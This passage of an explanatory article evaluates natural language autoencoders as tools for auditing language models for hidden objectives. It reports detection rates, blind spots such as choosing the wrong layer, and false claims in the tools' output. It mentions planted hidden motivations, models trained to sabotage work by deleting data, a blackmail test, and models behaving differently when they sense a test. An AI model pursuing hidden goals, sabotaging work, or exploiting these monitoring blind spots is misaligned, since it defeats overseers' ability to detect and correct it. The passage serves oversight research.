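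If a model's activations respond to the artificial look of tests, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use, whether or not it has any belief about being tested. But to conclude that the model deliberately behaves better under observation, an auditor would need to show what those activations do.

### Results on tasks with a known answer

The model from the auditing game allows a more direct test, because its hidden motivation was planted and the researchers know the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents different sets of tools. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the hidden motivation 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

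The NLA was trained on general text, not on the invented documents, so it could not have been retrieving their contents. In a typical success, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found NLA descriptions that linked this behaviour to known biases of reward models. Such descriptions are good evidence that the NLA drew on something the model had learned.

The result has important limits. The researchers used a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the individual biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours agents found. When agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the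 invented documents, ordinary search worked well and an NLA gave no benefit.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) later tested NLAs on more tasks. Mossing had also worked on the original method. The paper measured whether an NLA reveals knowledge that a model has not stated, shows that a hint misled the model, and detects when the model silently makes something up. It also extended the method so that NLAs could use several layers and positions, handle long transcripts better and produce fewer false claims, and these extensions improved the results. Performance on every test improved early in training, but long training made it worse on some tests.

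Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) also found mixed results in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. As training continued, descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but contained more unsupported details, whereas the developers had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. The two groups may have measured different things, but neither found that better reconstruction made the descriptions more truthful. Lek and colleagues propose training the verbalizer on how well a description narrows down the range of possible activations, instead of on how closely one reconstruction matches the original activation.

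### Why a clean result shows little

Neel Nanda has stressed that an interpretability tool can give researchers good reason to act when it finds a problem, but gives them little reason to think a model is safe when it finds nothing. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he recommended using interpretability as one safeguard among several.

A rough calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective. Suppose also that an audit detects it in 13 per cent of them, about the same rate as the agents with an NLA, and raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of the other models.

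| Invented numbers | Audit finds a problem | Audit finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective | 13 | 87 |
| No hidden objective | 9 | 891 |

Before the audit, the chance that a given model has a hidden objective is 10 per cent. That chance rises to about 59 per cent (13 out of 22) if the audit reports one, but falls only to about 9 per cent (87 out of 978) if it doesn't.

A finding is not proof, since 9 of the 22 alarms in this calculation are false. But an alarm gives auditors something specific to investigate, which they don't have for the 87 missed models. The descriptions of a Russian-speaking user, for example, were only a clue until researchers found the faulty training data.

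Repeating the audit may not help much. If ten audits were independent, only about 25 of the 100 models with hidden objectives would go undetected in all ten. But audits that use the same tool share its blind spots, and an NLA applied to the wrong layer could miss the same objective every time.

NLAs have missed even things that a model wrote openly. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the NLA detected suspicion of a test less often than the model expressed it in writing. This was partly because the researchers examined only 50 tokens from very long responses. But even the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

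This asymmetry depends on how much the audit misses. If the audit in the example caught 99 of the 100 hidden objectives, only 1 of the 892 models with a clean result would have a hidden objective, and a clean result would be very reassuring. But current tools miss a lot, and nobody knows how much they miss in models whose faults arose by accident. Planted faults can provide an estimate, but they may be easier to find than accidental ones. Anthropic later trained three models to sabotage its work, for instance by deleting data, to see whether its audits would expose them. It calls these models "overt saboteurs" because it did not train them to hide their behaviour from auditors, so catching all three would not show that its audits could catch a model that hides its behaviour.

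Companies that use these tools acknowledge the limit. ZURB's *You can see inside the model now* reports that Goodfire's Tom McGrath wants a stronger guarantee for audits, because something may be present without showing up. OpenAI added a similar caution about behavioural tests a week after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

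### Weak methods and missing standards

Most of the problems in these audits would remain even if everyone agreed on what an explanation is. NLA explanations still contain made-up details and usually cover a single layer. Describing one activation can take hundreds of tokens, so it is impractical to examine every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. An agreed definition would not have raised the success rate of 12 to 15 per cent or identified the layer that holds a hidden objective. Barez and colleagues also say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are adequate for the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss.

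The lack of standards also caused smaller problems, including poor choices of success criteria. A team that judges an NLA by reconstruction will keep training it, but Bazzani and Mossing found that further training can make it worse at some of the auditing tasks it is meant for. FVE was a convenient proxy, as reconstruction error had been for SAEs, and developers could make the mistake of relying on such a proxy even when their method was sound.

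Results also became hard to compare. The original scoring of the agents' reports gave too little weight to evidence from a model's internals compared with evidence from its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rules to give evidence from internals more credit, and also used a different AI model as the auditor. The rule change was reasonable, because an auditor that reads the answer from the model's activations has found it. They settled the new rules before grading all the runs, so comparisons within their study are fair. But the win rates cannot show how much auditing has improved since the earlier experiments.

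Readers of a system card also cannot easily tell which claims researchers have tested. "The description mentions a grader" and "the model is trying to mislead the grader" may appear in the same paragraph, although the second needs much more evidence. Šekrst and Geld propose rules that would help. Developers would report what identifies an activation separately from what it supposedly does, and mark its supposed function as a hypothesis until an intervention confirms it. They would also publish how often the tool makes false claims about the input, as a minimum estimate of how often it is wrong about the model's reasoning. An exploratory study could stop there, but an audit would have to test the claims it relies on.

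The minimum estimate is questionable, because a tool might make more mistakes about a text's details than about the model's reasoning. The other rules seem sensible and fairly easy to follow, and a developer could adopt them without settling what a belief or an explanation is. They would make it harder for a developer, or a regulator reading its system card, to mistake a fluent description for a tested one, but they would not uncover a hidden objective that the tool had missed.
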